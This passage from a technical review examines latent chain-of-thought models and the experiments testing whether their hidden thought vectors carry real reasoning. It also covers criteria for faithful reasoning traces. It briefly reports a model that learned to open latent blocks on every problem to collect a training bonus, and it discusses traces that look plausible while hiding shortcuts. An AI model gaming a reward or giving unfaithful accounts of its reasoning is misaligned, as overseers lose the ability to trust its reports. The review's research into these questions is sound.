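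Chang and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion. They describe early thought vectors as "causal hubs" that have a particularly strong effect on the answer. These are their main results:

| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all thought vectors | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Rotate an early vector towards one that supports the answer | 21.5% |
| Adjust an early vector to make the correct answer more likely | 24.1% |
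| Replace all thought vectors with another problem's | 2.5% |
| Replace the written reasoning with another problem's | 95.0% |

The first two rows only weakly support a hub. Keeping the first thought vector reduced the changes by only 2 percentage points, so that vector alone can't explain most of them. The edits in the next two rows were designed to push the model toward a particular answer. They show that a vector at that position can influence the output, as amplification did on the logic puzzles, but not that the original vector contained part of the solution.

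Swapping in another problem's latent thoughts is the more informative test, and it changed only 2.5% of answers. Chang and colleagues still interpret the result as a transfer of reasoning plans, because the model moved towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. If the 48.3% counts how often the other answer became more likely, we would expect about half by chance. Their result is closer to Zhang and colleagues' than their conclusion suggests, because the models in both studies answered much the same with another problem's thoughts.

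They also report that editing the thought vectors during normal use raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points across several benchmarks. The gains are consistent, but each is about the size of the sampling error on a test as large as GSM8k, which has 1,319 problems.

### The dispute over Switch

In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the clearest claim that a large model computes something essential in its latent steps. Their model, Switch, is based on Qwen3-8B and solves competition maths problems. It reasons mostly in words, but can produce one marker to start a block of latent steps and another to return to text. The researchers force each block to have at least four steps.

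They replaced the thought vectors in these blocks with zeros or with random vectors of the same length, or skipped the latent steps altogether. Their main results come from problems where Switch had used a latent block and had given the right answer:

| Intervention | Still correct | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – |
| Random vectors | 90.5% | −9.5 points |
| Latent steps skipped | 81.0% | −19.0 points |
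| Zeros | 33.3% | −66.7 points |

Yang and colleagues don't state how many problems this includes. The percentages fit 21 problems exactly, with 19, 17 and 7 still correct. A multiple of 21 would fit too, but their other results also suggest a small sample. Over all the problems they tested, accuracy was 72% with random vectors, 70% with the steps skipped and 42% with zeros. Skipping changed 26% of the answers and zeros changed 48%. All five percentages are even, as they must be with 50 problems. With the full test set of 500, all five would be even by chance only about 3% of the time.

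The two estimates also agree. The version of Switch in this experiment used latent blocks on 58% of problems and got 68% of those right, or about 20 out of every 50 problems.

With 21 problems, most of the ordering is uncertain. Random vectors reduced the number of correct answers by two and skipping reduced it by four, so the researchers' claim that skipping is twice as harmful rests on a difference of two problems. Even in the most favourable case, a gap that size would arise by chance half the time. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 1 to 30% with random vectors and from 5 to 42% with skipping. Only zeros were clearly more harmful than the rest.

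The small losses may not be real either, because testing only problems the model had already solved creates the bias described earlier. Switch writes close to 2,000 tokens per problem, and a tiny disturbance early in such a long answer can change how it ends. Over all the tested problems, Switch scores 72% with random vectors, almost the same as the 72.6% this version scores unchanged on the full test set.

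Yang and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on the specific hidden state that Switch feeds back. Kshirsagar found a similar ordering in chess, where zeros did severe damage and random vectors did little or none, but he concluded that his model's thoughts had no content that mattered. Yang and colleagues treat zeros as the real test, whereas Kshirsagar relies on random vectors.

Kshirsagar has the better argument on this point. Zeros and random vectors contain equally little information about the problem, so the large gap between their results is probably because zeros do some additional harm, as they did in chess.

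Yang and colleagues argue that a random vector "preserves local geometry", but it keeps only the original vector's length and almost nothing of its direction. They also take the fact that random vectors do almost no harm as proof that the latent computation isn't just any non-zero input. This result points to the opposite conclusion, since almost any input of normal length seems to be good enough.

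Their other evidence is that Switch does its latent work in the first step of each block. At every latent step, including the first, the model gives a probability close to 1 to the marker that ends the block. Words related to the problem, such as "inverse", "arc" and "angle" for a trigonometry problem, appear among the decoded tokens only at the first step. These words show that the state contains the topic of the problem the model has just read, but none of them is an intermediate result.

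They also report 53.0% accuracy without the four-step minimum and 70.0% with it. The two figures come from different stages of training, so the minimum may not explain the whole gap.

None of this proves that Switch's thoughts are empty. A loss of two problems out of 21 is compatible with a real effect of 10 or 20 points, and Switch could be compensating by working out the missing result in its written text. Its overall accuracy doesn't settle the question either, because the best version of Switch scored 79.3% and a model trained on the same data to reason entirely in words scored 80.6%. The pause-token model in the same comparison scored only 14.6%, but it wrote about 15 tokens per problem and Switch wrote more than 1,700, so the gap is mostly due to the written reasoning.

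Running the interventions on all 500 problems would give nearly 200 that Switch solves with a latent block, enough to measure a 10-point loss in accuracy to within about 4 points. A second run without interventions would show how many answers change anyway, and counting the unreadable answers would show whether zeros disrupt the reasoning or only the output.

The decisive test would be to swap latent vectors between two versions of a problem that differ in one number and check whether Switch gives the other version's answer. If the swapped vectors lower accuracy no more than random ones do, the next step is to train a version of Switch with one fixed, learned vector in every latent block. If that version performs as well as the original, feeding the hidden state back provides no benefit beyond that of a constant vector.

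## Why does training produce fixed scaffolds, and what prevents it?

A model like Coconut can attend to the whole question while it writes the answer, so training can often lower the loss without putting anything useful into the thought vectors. This explanation has the best experimental support of those proposed for fixed scaffolds. Two other proposed causes are that hidden states differ from the word embeddings a model normally takes as input, and that the vectors drift towards a constant as the model keeps feeding them back. Both are plausible, but neither has had a clean test.

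The explanations concern two failures that can reinforce each other. If a model ignores its thought vectors, training does not push them to differ between problems. Vectors that hardly differ carry little information about the particular problem, so the model gains little by using them. No experiment has established which failure comes first.

### What the loss rewards

A model computes its thought vectors $Z$ from the question $X$ by a fixed procedure. Anyone who knows the question therefore learns nothing more about the answer $Y$ from the thought vectors:

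$$H(Y \mid X, Z) = H(Y \mid X)$$

Each side is the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach with that information. The two sides are equal, so informative thought vectors can't lower the best possible loss. They can only save computation. An answer position has a limited number of layers, and if a thought vector already holds the 3 cuts a year, those layers don't have to compute that number. If the layers can compute it without help, training no longer favors informative thought vectors.

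Hiding the question from the answer changes this, because the best possible loss becomes $H(Y \mid Z)$. In a ProsQA puzzle with two equally likely options, that loss is 1 bit if the thought vectors are constant and zero if they identify the right option.

The image-masking experiment by Viveiros and colleagues tests this explanation most directly, because the same architecture used its latent tokens only when the photo no longer showed the relevant region.

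A model doesn't always bypass its latent positions when the answer can attend to the question directly. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied a model with six latent positions on a task where each step needs the previous result. When the researchers blocked the answer's attention to the latent positions and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%, although the answer could still attend to the question. They then unblocked one position at a time and found that an intermediate result reached the answer mainly through the early and middle latent positions. This fits the idea that a model uses its latent positions when a direct answer takes too much computation. But because the experiment blocks whole positions, it doesn't separate the effect of the thought vectors from the effect of what the layers compute at those positions.

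### Weak and strong supervision

The loss in Coconut also scores only the remaining text, and says nothing about what the latent steps should contain. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, tested whether this matters by comparing four methods on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2-1B:

| Method | Supervision | What training requires of the latent steps |
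|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Weak | Nothing directly |
| CODI | Weak | A match with the teacher at one token before the answer |
| SIM-CoT | Strong | A decoder must be able to reconstruct a written step from each latent token |
| CoLaR | Strong | Each latent token must match the average of five consecutive tokens of the written solution |

SIM-CoT can be added to either Coconut or CODI, and they used the CODI version.

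They first varied the number of latent steps at test time. On GSM8k, accuracy generally rose with more steps, but the Llama version of CODI still scored about 30% with no latent steps. On ProsQA, the number of steps, even zero, made almost no difference to the accuracy of any method except CoLaR. Without latent steps, CoLaR fell to almost 0% on GSM8k and to about 50%, which is chance level, on ProsQA.

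They then added very strong random noise to the latent embedding just before the model wrote its answer. For comparison, they did the same to the last token of a written solution. These are the accuracies without and with noise, in per cent:

| Method | GSM8k, Llama | ProsQA, Llama | GSM8k, GPT-2 | ProsQA, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0 → 20.6 | 99.4 → 99.4 | 34.1 → 3.8 | 97.8 → 89.0 |
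| CODI | 55.6 → 27.5 | 100 → 99.6 | 43.6 → 8.9 | 80.8 → 80.8 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0 → 10.1 | 100 → 97.6 | 42.2 → 7.1 | 80.6 → 75.6 |
| CoLaR | 25.2 → 3.3 | 98.2 → 60.9 | 18.4 → 2.8 | 77.5 → 46.8 |
| Written reasoning | 61.7 → 0.0 | 90.6 → 0.4 | 43.6 → 0.1 | 81.0 → 0.0 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts. The Llama results on GSM8k support this conclusion, since the weakly supervised models kept about half of their accuracy under noise and the strongly supervised ones kept less than a fifth. The GPT-2 results don't show this pattern. Coconut kept the smallest share of its GSM8k accuracy (11%) and CODI the largest (20%), with both strongly supervised methods in between. On ProsQA, only CoLaR depended heavily on its latent tokens. SIM-CoT kept over 90% of its accuracy on both models, so supervising every step didn't stop it from bypassing its latent tokens.

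The word "shortcut" also makes ordinary behaviour sound suspicious. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports 28.8% accuracy on GSM8k for a Llama 3.2-1B model trained to answer directly. CODI's accuracy under noise is about the same, at 27.5%, so the noise seems to have removed the benefit of latent reasoning and left the model's ability to answer without it.

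The noise is more than 100 times as long as the vector it disturbs. Each layer adds its output to the vector at that position, so noise this large probably also overwhelms whatever the layers retrieve from the question. The test therefore removes the model's ability to compute at that position as well as the content of the thought.

It can also break the output, which is probably why written reasoning collapsed. Accuracy on ProsQA fell to 0.4% or less, far below guessing, even though the rest of the written solution was still available to the model. So the last row isn't evidence that models depend more on written reasoning than on latent reasoning.

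### What stronger supervision costs

CoLaR relied on its latent tokens, but its accuracy was poor. With either base model, it did no better on GSM8k than a model trained to answer directly. Strong supervision may not always reduce accuracy, because SIM-CoT was about as accurate as CODI. When Yang and colleagues reimplemented the methods on Qwen3-8B, CoLaR was the most accurate of the three they compared, with 78.5% on GSM8k against 76.1% for Coconut and 76.4% for CODI.

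According to Cui and colleagues, strong supervision has another drawback because it leaves fewer possible answers open. They sampled 100 answers to each GSM8k problem and counted the distinct ones. On GPT-2, a revised version of Coconut averaged 15.8 distinct answers, CODI 13.0, SIM-CoT 13.6 and CoLaR 3.2. On Llama, the averages were 10.0, 6.4, 7.5 and 7.6. CODI has weaker supervision than SIM-CoT but gave fewer distinct answers on both models, so the evidence for this drawback comes mostly from CoLaR's result on GPT-2.

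It isn't clear that this variety is worth keeping either. In a separate test, the revised Coconut took one latent step and then wrote out the rest of its reasoning. At least one of 100 samples was correct for 82% of problems, compared with 62% when it wrote out the first step too. But the most common answer was correct 44% of the time in both cases, so the added variety didn't make the model better at choosing an answer. With five latent steps, the most common answer was correct 39% of the time, against 44% for written reasoning.

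The number of distinct next steps rose only from 18.8 after one latent step to 20.4 after two, then fell to 15.8 after five. A breadth-first search should keep adding branches, so Cui and colleagues conclude that the model prunes them.

### Taking the answer out of the loss

A small experiment in Cui and colleagues' appendix tests the effect of the loss more directly. They changed Coconut's training in two ways. Later stages reused examples from earlier stages, so the model kept practising how to continue in words after a few latent steps. In the early stages, they also scored only the next written step, which kept the model from learning to jump from the question to the answer. These are the results for GPT-2 on ProsQA:

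| Training | No noise | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Original Coconut | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Reused examples | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| Only the next step scored early on | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Both changes | 93.6% | 4.4% |

(Their main results give 89.0% for the original model with noise.)

With both changes, the model became highly sensitive to its latent tokens but lost 4 points of accuracy. The architecture and visible question stayed the same, so the training procedure must have caused the difference. But 4.4% is again far below the 50% expected from guessing. Under noise, the model mostly failed to name either option, so the result could reflect broken output as well as lost information. Swapping thought vectors between puzzles would distinguish these two effects.

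Reusing examples also raised GSM8k accuracy from 34.1% to 41.1%. Cui and colleagues suspect that the later stages of ordinary Coconut training overwrite what the model learned earlier. When they gave the original model fewer latent steps than usual, it often answered at once instead of writing out the missing steps.

### One span at a time or all at once

The order in which written steps disappear may also matter. Switch, the model for competition maths, starts from written solutions in which Yang and colleagues marked the stretches where the base model was uncertain about the next word. They then replaced the text in these spans with latent steps and compared two schedules:

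- In the sequential schedule, the first span becomes latent, then the first two, and so on, much as Coconut replaces one written step at a time.
- In the parallel schedule, every span becomes latent at once. Each starts with up to two latent steps and grows to at most 16.

They report that the parallel schedule was "substantially better", but give no figures. They argue that the sequential schedule leaves most of the solution as ordinary text, which the model can predict without computing anything in its latent steps. The parallel schedule disturbs every span, so the text in between has to depend on the latent states.

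This explanation is a conjecture. Testing it would require replacing the latent states in both models and showing that only the parallel model relies on them. Random vectors in the parallel model's latent blocks had little effect, which weakens the conjecture. Under the sequential schedule, earlier spans stay latent when the next one is replaced, so the schedule disturbs more than one span at a time, contrary to the paper's description.

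Still, the explanation would fit the chess model, where Kshirsagar also removed one written section at a time and left three in place.

Reinforcement learning may come too late to change the thoughts. Yang and colleagues' abstract says that their method sends gradients through the latent computation, but their limitations section says that gradients flow through the text alone, so the earlier curriculum mainly shapes the latent states. (In chess, a run that did give the thoughts a training signal performed worse.)

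Rewarding a model for using latent steps doesn't ensure that the steps are useful, either. Switch received a bonus for correct answers that included a latent block. After about 1,200 training steps, it began opening latent blocks on every problem. The average rose from about 1 to 13 blocks per problem, while the model's reward fell. Yang and colleagues used an earlier checkpoint.

### Hidden states in place of word embeddings

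During pretraining, a transformer takes only word embeddings as input. The hidden states that Coconut feeds back as input serve a different purpose and may lie in a different region of the vector space. Liu, Min and Cheng (2026) argue in *Latent Thoughts Tuning* that this mismatch makes training unstable and causes the thoughts to collapse. They expect the mismatch to be worst in models such as Llama 3.1-8B, which use one table to embed input words and another to score output words. Smaller Llama models use the same table for both.

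Their remedy mixes vocabulary information into each thought vector. Suppose the model has reached the third step of the lawn problem and gives "3" a probability of 0.8 and "4" a probability of 0.2. The method averages the embeddings of these tokens in the same proportions, then combines the result with a hidden state $h$:

$$e_{\text{pred}} = 0.8\,E(3) + 0.2\,E(4), \qquad z = \alpha h + (1 - \alpha)\, e_{\text{pred}}$$

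The average lies within the region spanned by the word embeddings, so the combined vector is at most $\alpha$ times as far from that region as $h$ is, or at most half as far when $\alpha = 0.5$.

These are average accuracies on four sets of maths problems, in per cent:

| Base model | Written reasoning | Coconut | Vocabulary mixture alone | Latent Thoughts Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 29.9 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
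| Llama 3.2-3B | 50.5 | 50.3 | 44.5 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 61.7 | 41.5 | 66.0 | 70.3 |

Coconut did worse on the 8B model than on the 3B model, and leaving out the mixing stage lowered Latent Thoughts Tuning's score by 23.5 points at 8B but only 8.0 at 3B. The mismatch explanation predicts both results. However, the 8B model differs from the others in size as well as in its embedding tables, and leaving out the mixing also removes a whole stage of training. Coconut doesn't always fail at this scale. With Qwen3-8B it scored 76.1% on GSM8k, far above the 28.4% that Yang and colleagues got from a model trained to answer directly.

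Liu and colleagues also compared latent tokens across problems. Coconut's tokens converged after two steps, while theirs were still distinct at the sixth. This is evidence that mixing keeps the vectors varied, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on the variation. The model's accuracy doesn't show this either, because the model also writes part of its reasoning in words.

Mismatch alone can't explain the chess scaffold. The mismatch should have been greatest in the original Qwen model, before any training on fed-back vectors, but the vectors became nearly constant only after the curriculum.

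### Drift under repeated feedback

Thoughts often become more alike as a model keeps feeding them back as input. This happened in the image models that Li and colleagues tested and, to a lesser extent, in the trained chess model.

One possible cause is that each pass shrinks the differences between its inputs. If every pass halved a difference of 10, less than 1 would be left after four passes. But each latent position can also attend to the question. If this added 4 to the difference on each pass, the difference would settle at 8 instead of 0. So the latent tokens would drift towards a constant only if the model also took little from the question.

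Feedback doesn't have this effect in every model. In the original Qwen model, the fourth thought varied more between boards than the first did. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that CODI's six latent tokens alternate between two vectors instead of settling on one. The average similarity was 0.69 among the odd positions and 0.80 among the even ones, but the similarity between odd and even positions was only 0.25. This matches the alternation that Aswal and colleagues found in CODI on GPT-2.

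*SIM-CoT* (2025) comes closest to testing the effect of longer feedback. As Coconut's training added latent tokens, accuracy dropped sharply after the fifth, and in a collapsed model the latent vectors became nearly identical. But Coconut's curriculum removes written steps as it adds latent ones, so either change could be responsible. So far, drift has been observed in some models but not established as a cause. Isolating its effect would require varying the number of feedback passes while keeping the written text and the number of positions the same.

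### Giving each latent step a target

SIM-CoT's remedy is to train a decoder to recover one written step from each latent token. For the lawn problem, the first token should let the decoder write "4 − 2 = 2" and the second "2 / 0.5 = 4". A constant vector would fail, because the right step changes from problem to problem. (The decoder has no role once training is over.)

The gains in accuracy are modest. In the comparison by Fan and colleagues, adding SIM-CoT to CODI raised GSM8k accuracy from 52.7% to 56.1% on Llama 3.2-1B and from 60.8% to 62.3% on the 3B model. The 3B model scored 71.5% with written reasoning. Cui and colleagues' noise test gives some evidence that latent tokens causally affect answers on arithmetic, but very little that they do on logic puzzles.

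The last latent tokens also often have no supervision target, because the model always has six latent tokens but 99% of the training problems have fewer than six steps. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found that the last three tokens had an average similarity of 0.81 with each other, compared with 0.59 for the first three.

Its proposed solution assigns the latent tokens to different prototypes and trains each token to encode a distinct part of the written reasoning. The paper reports similarity only between token positions, and low similarity there doesn't rule out a fixed scaffold.

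LOTUS, a model by Fan and colleagues, has many more latent positions, arranged in six blocks of 25, with one block for each written step. It runs all the blocks through the network in parallel, repeatedly, adding the previous output to a learned embedding each time. After the last pass, the training loss scores every position on how well it predicts a single token of the written solution, so one position in the first block might have to produce "4" and the next "−".

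On Llama 3.2-3B, LOTUS scored 70.0% on GSM8k, close to the score with written reasoning, and took 133 milliseconds to reason instead of 339. The researchers could read 70.9% of the written solution's tokens directly from LOTUS's latent states, each as the model's top choice. These tokens differ between problems, so the states depend on the input.

The same architecture trained on the answer alone still reached 63.3% accuracy, although only 9.4% of its tokens were readable in this way. Adding the targets made the states far more readable but improved accuracy only somewhat. The model without targets may have stored information in a form that the readout couldn't decode, or solved much of the problem elsewhere.

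In the main paper, running the loop once instead of six times cut accuracy to 22.7%, which shows that LOTUS needs the repeated computation. But the paper doesn't report swapping or replacing the latent states, and LOTUS can still attend to the question when it produces the answer, so readable steps don't prove that the answer depends on them.

### Passing thoughts through words

*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) has the model reason while it reads the question. After each short chunk of the question, a small decoder writes a thought in words, or nothing if there is nothing to work out yet. A second module compresses the thought into a set of vectors, which the model adds to the next chunk in one of its first layers. During training, the model receives the correct thoughts, so it learns to use the resulting vectors before it has to produce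 them itself.

On GSM8k-style problems, this method scored 42.2% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 32.7% for Coconut, 34.1% for direct answering and 60.5% for written reasoning. On questions that combine two facts, it matched written reasoning.

Its results on coin flips are better evidence that the model uses its thoughts. The task is to say which side of a coin is up after a series of flips. After training on at most 10 flips, the model was 98.4% accurate on series of up to 100. A model that answered directly got 54.7%, about the same as guessing, so attending to the question wasn't enough.

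Input dependence is easy to check in this design because people can read the thoughts. Some errors also suggest that the answer depends on the thoughts. One problem describes a building with 15 floors of 8 units each, three quarters of them occupied, and asks how many units are unoccupied on each floor. Before reaching the question, the model worked out that 30 units were unoccupied in the whole building, and it answered 30. When the question came first, it worked out that 6 units per floor were occupied and answered 2. Putting the question first in all the problems the model had got wrong raised overall accuracy from 42.2% to 48.7%.

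Moving the question changes the prompt as well as the thoughts, so this isn't a controlled intervention. Amos and colleagues could test causal use by inserting the state for "heads" into a series where the coin should show tails, but their main results don't include such a test.

### Restricting the other route

An information bottleneck limits how much information can reach the output, or which path it can take. *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize* (2026) uses one for questions about images. Training gradually introduces a mask that stops the answer from attending to the image and the question, until all information from them has to pass through the latent tokens. Some of these tokens have training targets tied to the image, while the rest are trained only on the answer.

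With the full mask in place, constant latent tokens would reduce accuracy to chance, so accuracy above chance is evidence that the tokens depend on the input and that the model uses them. It isn't evidence of this if the mask is removed at test time, because the model can use the direct route again. The paper's main results compare accuracy on visual benchmarks, which doesn't show how a model would respond to latent tokens from another image.

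*LaME* (2026) uses a softer bottleneck in a model that turns text and images into vectors for search. It adds a small number of "reason tokens" and trains their hidden states $Z$ to keep information that helps predict the retrieval target $Y$ (high $I(Z; Y)$) and discard the rest of the input $X$ (low $I(Z; X)$). A fixed scaffold satisfies the second aim perfectly, so only the first pushes the states to vary with the input. The final output can also still attend to the original input, so *LaME* encourages informative states without making the model depend on them.

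Forcing a model to use its latent states doesn't guarantee better answers, either. The image model CVRR had to use them, but it was no more accurate than its normally trained counterpart.

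## Can latent reasoning be faithful if its tokens are a fixed pattern?

A fixed pattern of latent reasoning tokens can't be a faithful record of how a model reached a particular answer, because the pattern is the same for every answer. The model may still reason about the problem, but it does so outside those tokens.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. It distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded 30, 40 and 70 from the latent positions of a model working on the problem about Carmen's puzzles. These numbers are a plausible explanation because a person would write down the same ones, but we can't tell from them whether the model got 70 by adding 30 and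 40.

### Three requirements

For a model's intermediate steps, faithfulness comes down to three requirements:

1. Variation: the trace differs when the computation differs.
2. Dependence: the answer depends on what the trace contains.
3. Readability: an observer can correctly work out what the trace contains.

Variation follows from an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many earlier tests of explanations: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Dissimilar decisions should therefore have dissimilar explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because one counterexample disproves it, while a proof would have to cover a huge number of inputs.

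Latent tokens can vary with the input and still be unfaithful. Suppose a model wrongly answers that John pays 600 dollars a year because it worked with 6 cuts instead of 3. A faithful trace would contain the 6. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against judging faithfulness by human-provided correct answers, since an explanation should also account for a model's mistakes. Yet studies of latent tokens often count how many decoded numbers match the correct written solution. When the model answers wrongly, it would be more informative to check whether the decoded numbers lead to its answer.

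How readable a thought vector is depends on the observer as well as the vector. The vector is a step in a computation, and it becomes an explanation only when someone decodes it. Faithfulness is therefore a property of the vector and the decoding method together.

The invented models from earlier meet different requirements:

| Thought vectors | Variation | Dependence | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
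| Fixed scaffold (Metronome, Ornament) | No | Metronome needs the vectors, but they contain nothing about the problem | Nothing about the problem to read |
| Readable but unused (Echo) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Used but unreadable (Ledger, if nobody could decode it) | Yes | Yes | No |

Each failure needs a different remedy. A better decoder would make Ledger's vectors faithful without changing the model. It wouldn't help with Echo, which works out the answer separately. If that calculation went wrong, Echo's vectors would still show the correct 3 cuts next to a wrong bill. With a fixed scaffold, an observer has to examine other parts of the network to explain the answer.

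Jacovi and Goldberg also propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or group of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. They argue that every explanation leaves something out, so critics can nearly always find an input where it fails. A graded answer suits Coconut, whose GPT-2 version relied on its latent thoughts for arithmetic but hardly at all for logic puzzles.

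### Why a constant can't explain a particular answer

Suppose a model answers 300 dollars for John's lawn and 500 dollars for a lawn that needs five cuts a year. Constant thought vectors can't explain the difference, because they were the same in both runs. They may still be a cause of the answers, since Metronome fails without its vectors. A calculator also fails without its battery, but the battery doesn't explain why 12 / 4 comes out as 3.

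It doesn't follow that the model did no reasoning. The calculation could have taken place in at least three other places:

- The prompt positions. The lawn problem mentions the 4 inches before the 2 inches, so the layers at the token "2" can already subtract one from the other.
- The layers at the latent positions. Attention brings in the question there, which is how DeepSeek V3 came to have partial results at identical dots.
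- The later text. The chess model writes three sections of analysis between its thoughts and its move.

A model that had memorised its answers could have the same constant vectors. We could distinguish it from one that calculates by changing the question. For example, if John cuts the grass at 5 inches instead of 4, it grows 3 inches between cuts, which takes six months, so he pays 200 dollars a year. A model that gets many such variations right is probably calculating, whether or not it does so in the latent tokens.

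The argument is also weaker for vectors that are only nearly constant. The part common to all boards can't explain why the chess model chose one move over another, but the remaining 6 to 10% might.

### "Pseudo-reasoning" and "weights over the scratchpad"

Zhang and colleagues call Coconut a "pseudo-reasoning mechanism" that produces plausible traces and conceals its dependence on shortcuts. Their swaps do show that the answers hardly depended on the content of the latent tokens. But they also suggest that the base model probably does the reasoning directly, with the latent tokens adding at most a weak bias. If so, the model does reason, but not in the latent tokens as supposed.

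"Plausible traces" is also an odd description of vectors that the same paper calls uninterpretable placeholders, because a trace has to be readable to convince anyone. The description would better fit a list of decoded numbers that the model didn't use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their account of why Coconut relies on shortcuts is largely speculative.

Kshirsagar's subtitle describes his paper as "a causal case for weights over the scratchpad". He is right that his model's gain from reinforcement learning didn't depend on the particular contents of its thoughts. But the contrast between weights and scratchpad is misleading, because reinforcement learning changes a model only by changing its weights. Any gain is therefore in the weights, including a gain from learning to use a scratchpad better. He also writes that training reshaped the weights rather than primarily improving computation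 at inference time, but new weights affect the model's behaviour only by changing that computation.

The model's weights are the same for every board, so they can't hold its intermediate results for a particular board. Those results could be in its internal states or in the written analysis. Kshirsagar states the scope of his findings more carefully than his subtitle does. He says the experiments show only that the gain in this setup doesn't require the model to read the content of the continuous thoughts, not that the thoughts are inert.

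### Hidden use and forced use

One objection is that the tests could miss thoughts the model does use if a backup circuit takes over when those thoughts are removed. The thoughts could then still be a faithful trace of the model's reasoning in a normal run.

This objection can apply only to vectors that contain some information about the problem, because a backup circuit can't hide the use of information that the vectors never had. It therefore doesn't apply to a pure scaffold. For the chess model, it leaves open only the possibility that the small differences between the vectors for different boards play some part.

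A model's thoughts aren't necessarily faithful just because it can't answer without them. Aswal and colleagues warn that stronger dependence on the thoughts, for instance through stronger supervision, doesn't by itself show that they implement faithful reasoning.

Suppose developers stop the answer from attending to the question about John's lawn. The model could work out the whole bill while reading the question and store only "300" in its thought vectors. The answer would depend on the vectors, and a lens might read the 300 correctly, but nobody would learn how the model got it. The vectors might also carry only a shortcut, such as a preference for option C if C was usually correct in training.

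Supervising every step has a different weakness. A thought vector in GPT-2 has 768 numbers, and the decoder that recovers "12 / 4 = 3" may use different directions from the ones the answer depends on. The answer would then depend on the vector, but not on the part of it that the decoder uses. To check, researchers could edit only the decoder's directions, so that the decoder outputs 5 cuts instead of 3. If the model uses the same information, its answer should change to 500.

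### Seddik and Fard's four properties

Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, set out four properties that thoughts need if they are to replace written reasoning:

| Property | What it requires | Fixed scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Replacing the written steps with the thought leaves the probabilities of the later text unchanged | Passes only if the model doesn't need the written steps |
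| Minimality | The thought keeps what the output needs and discards the rest of the input | Fails, because it discards everything |
| Separability | Outputs with different meanings have different thoughts | Fails |
| Stability | Rewording an output doesn't change its thought, and the thought reflects how likely the model is to give each answer | Passes on rewording, fails on the likelihoods |

They prove that none of the four properties follows from the other three. They call a set of thoughts valid if each thought can replace its text and two contexts share a thought exactly when they lead to the same distribution of outputs. For a finite set of inputs, a set of thoughts is valid exactly when it satisfies all four properties in their strongest form.

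To measure causality for a thought $T$, they compare the later word probabilities with those produced by the full written reasoning:

$$R(T) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(T)}{\mathrm{KL}(\varnothing)}$$

$\mathrm{KL}(T)$ is the distance from the original probabilities when the thought replaces the written steps, and $\mathrm{KL}(\varnothing)$ is the distance when nothing replaces them. The score is 1 if the thought works as well as the text and 0 if it adds nothing. The controls are a random vector and the thought from another question.

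Among models trained for latent reasoning on GSM8k, CODI and SIM-CoT had every property except minimality, while CoLaR had only separability and stability. Three methods that add latent steps without training failed on all four properties, and their thoughts recovered about as much of the written reasoning as thoughts from a different question did. CODI's result is further evidence that arithmetic thoughts can contain information about the particular problem. However, a method can pass the causality test without perfect substitution, because its score only has to be closer to 1 than to the random vector's score.

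The name "causality" is also easy to misread, because a model can depend heavily on its latent thoughts even if they are a poor substitute for the written steps. CoLaR failed this test, but in Cui and colleagues' experiments its accuracy on GSM8k fell to almost zero without latent steps. SIM-CoT, which adds a target for each step, gained less than CODI on this measure, so the added targets didn't help here either.

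Validity is different from faithfulness. Seddik and Fard deliberately leave out interpretability, which they consider a property of the observer, so a valid thought could be completely unreadable. Their definition also concerns which outputs a thought leads to, and includes little about how the model produces them. Suppose the model answers only "300", with the same certainty, for John's lawn and for a question about three train tickets at 100 dollars each. The two problems must then share a thought before the model has written anything, even though the lawn problem takes four steps and the ticket problem takes one.

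Wrong answers tended to have lower scores on all four measures, which suggests the measures capture something relevant. But harder problems could produce the same pattern by lowering both scores and accuracy. Seddik and Fard also do not yet measure whether rewording changes a thought.

### Does written reasoning do any better?

Written reasoning usually varies with the problem, and people can read the words. Whether the answer depends on it is less certain. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. Most of their tests have a close equivalent for thought vectors:

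| Change to the written reasoning | Problem it could reveal | Equivalent for thought vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | The model had settled on its answer earlier | End the latent phase early |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The model ignores the content | Swap in vectors from a problem with one different number |
| Replace it with dots | The benefit comes from extra computation that the text doesn't show | Use constant vectors or pause tokens |
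| Paraphrase it | The wording carries hidden information | No established test |

Written reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no gain over answering immediately, and paraphrasing it made little difference. Some newer models do benefit from filler, so the result with dots may not apply to them.

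How much the answers depended on written reasoning didn't always match how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, it raised accuracy by only about one point, but the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except algebra. Larger models also produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, since passing it can't prove that the reasoning is faithful.

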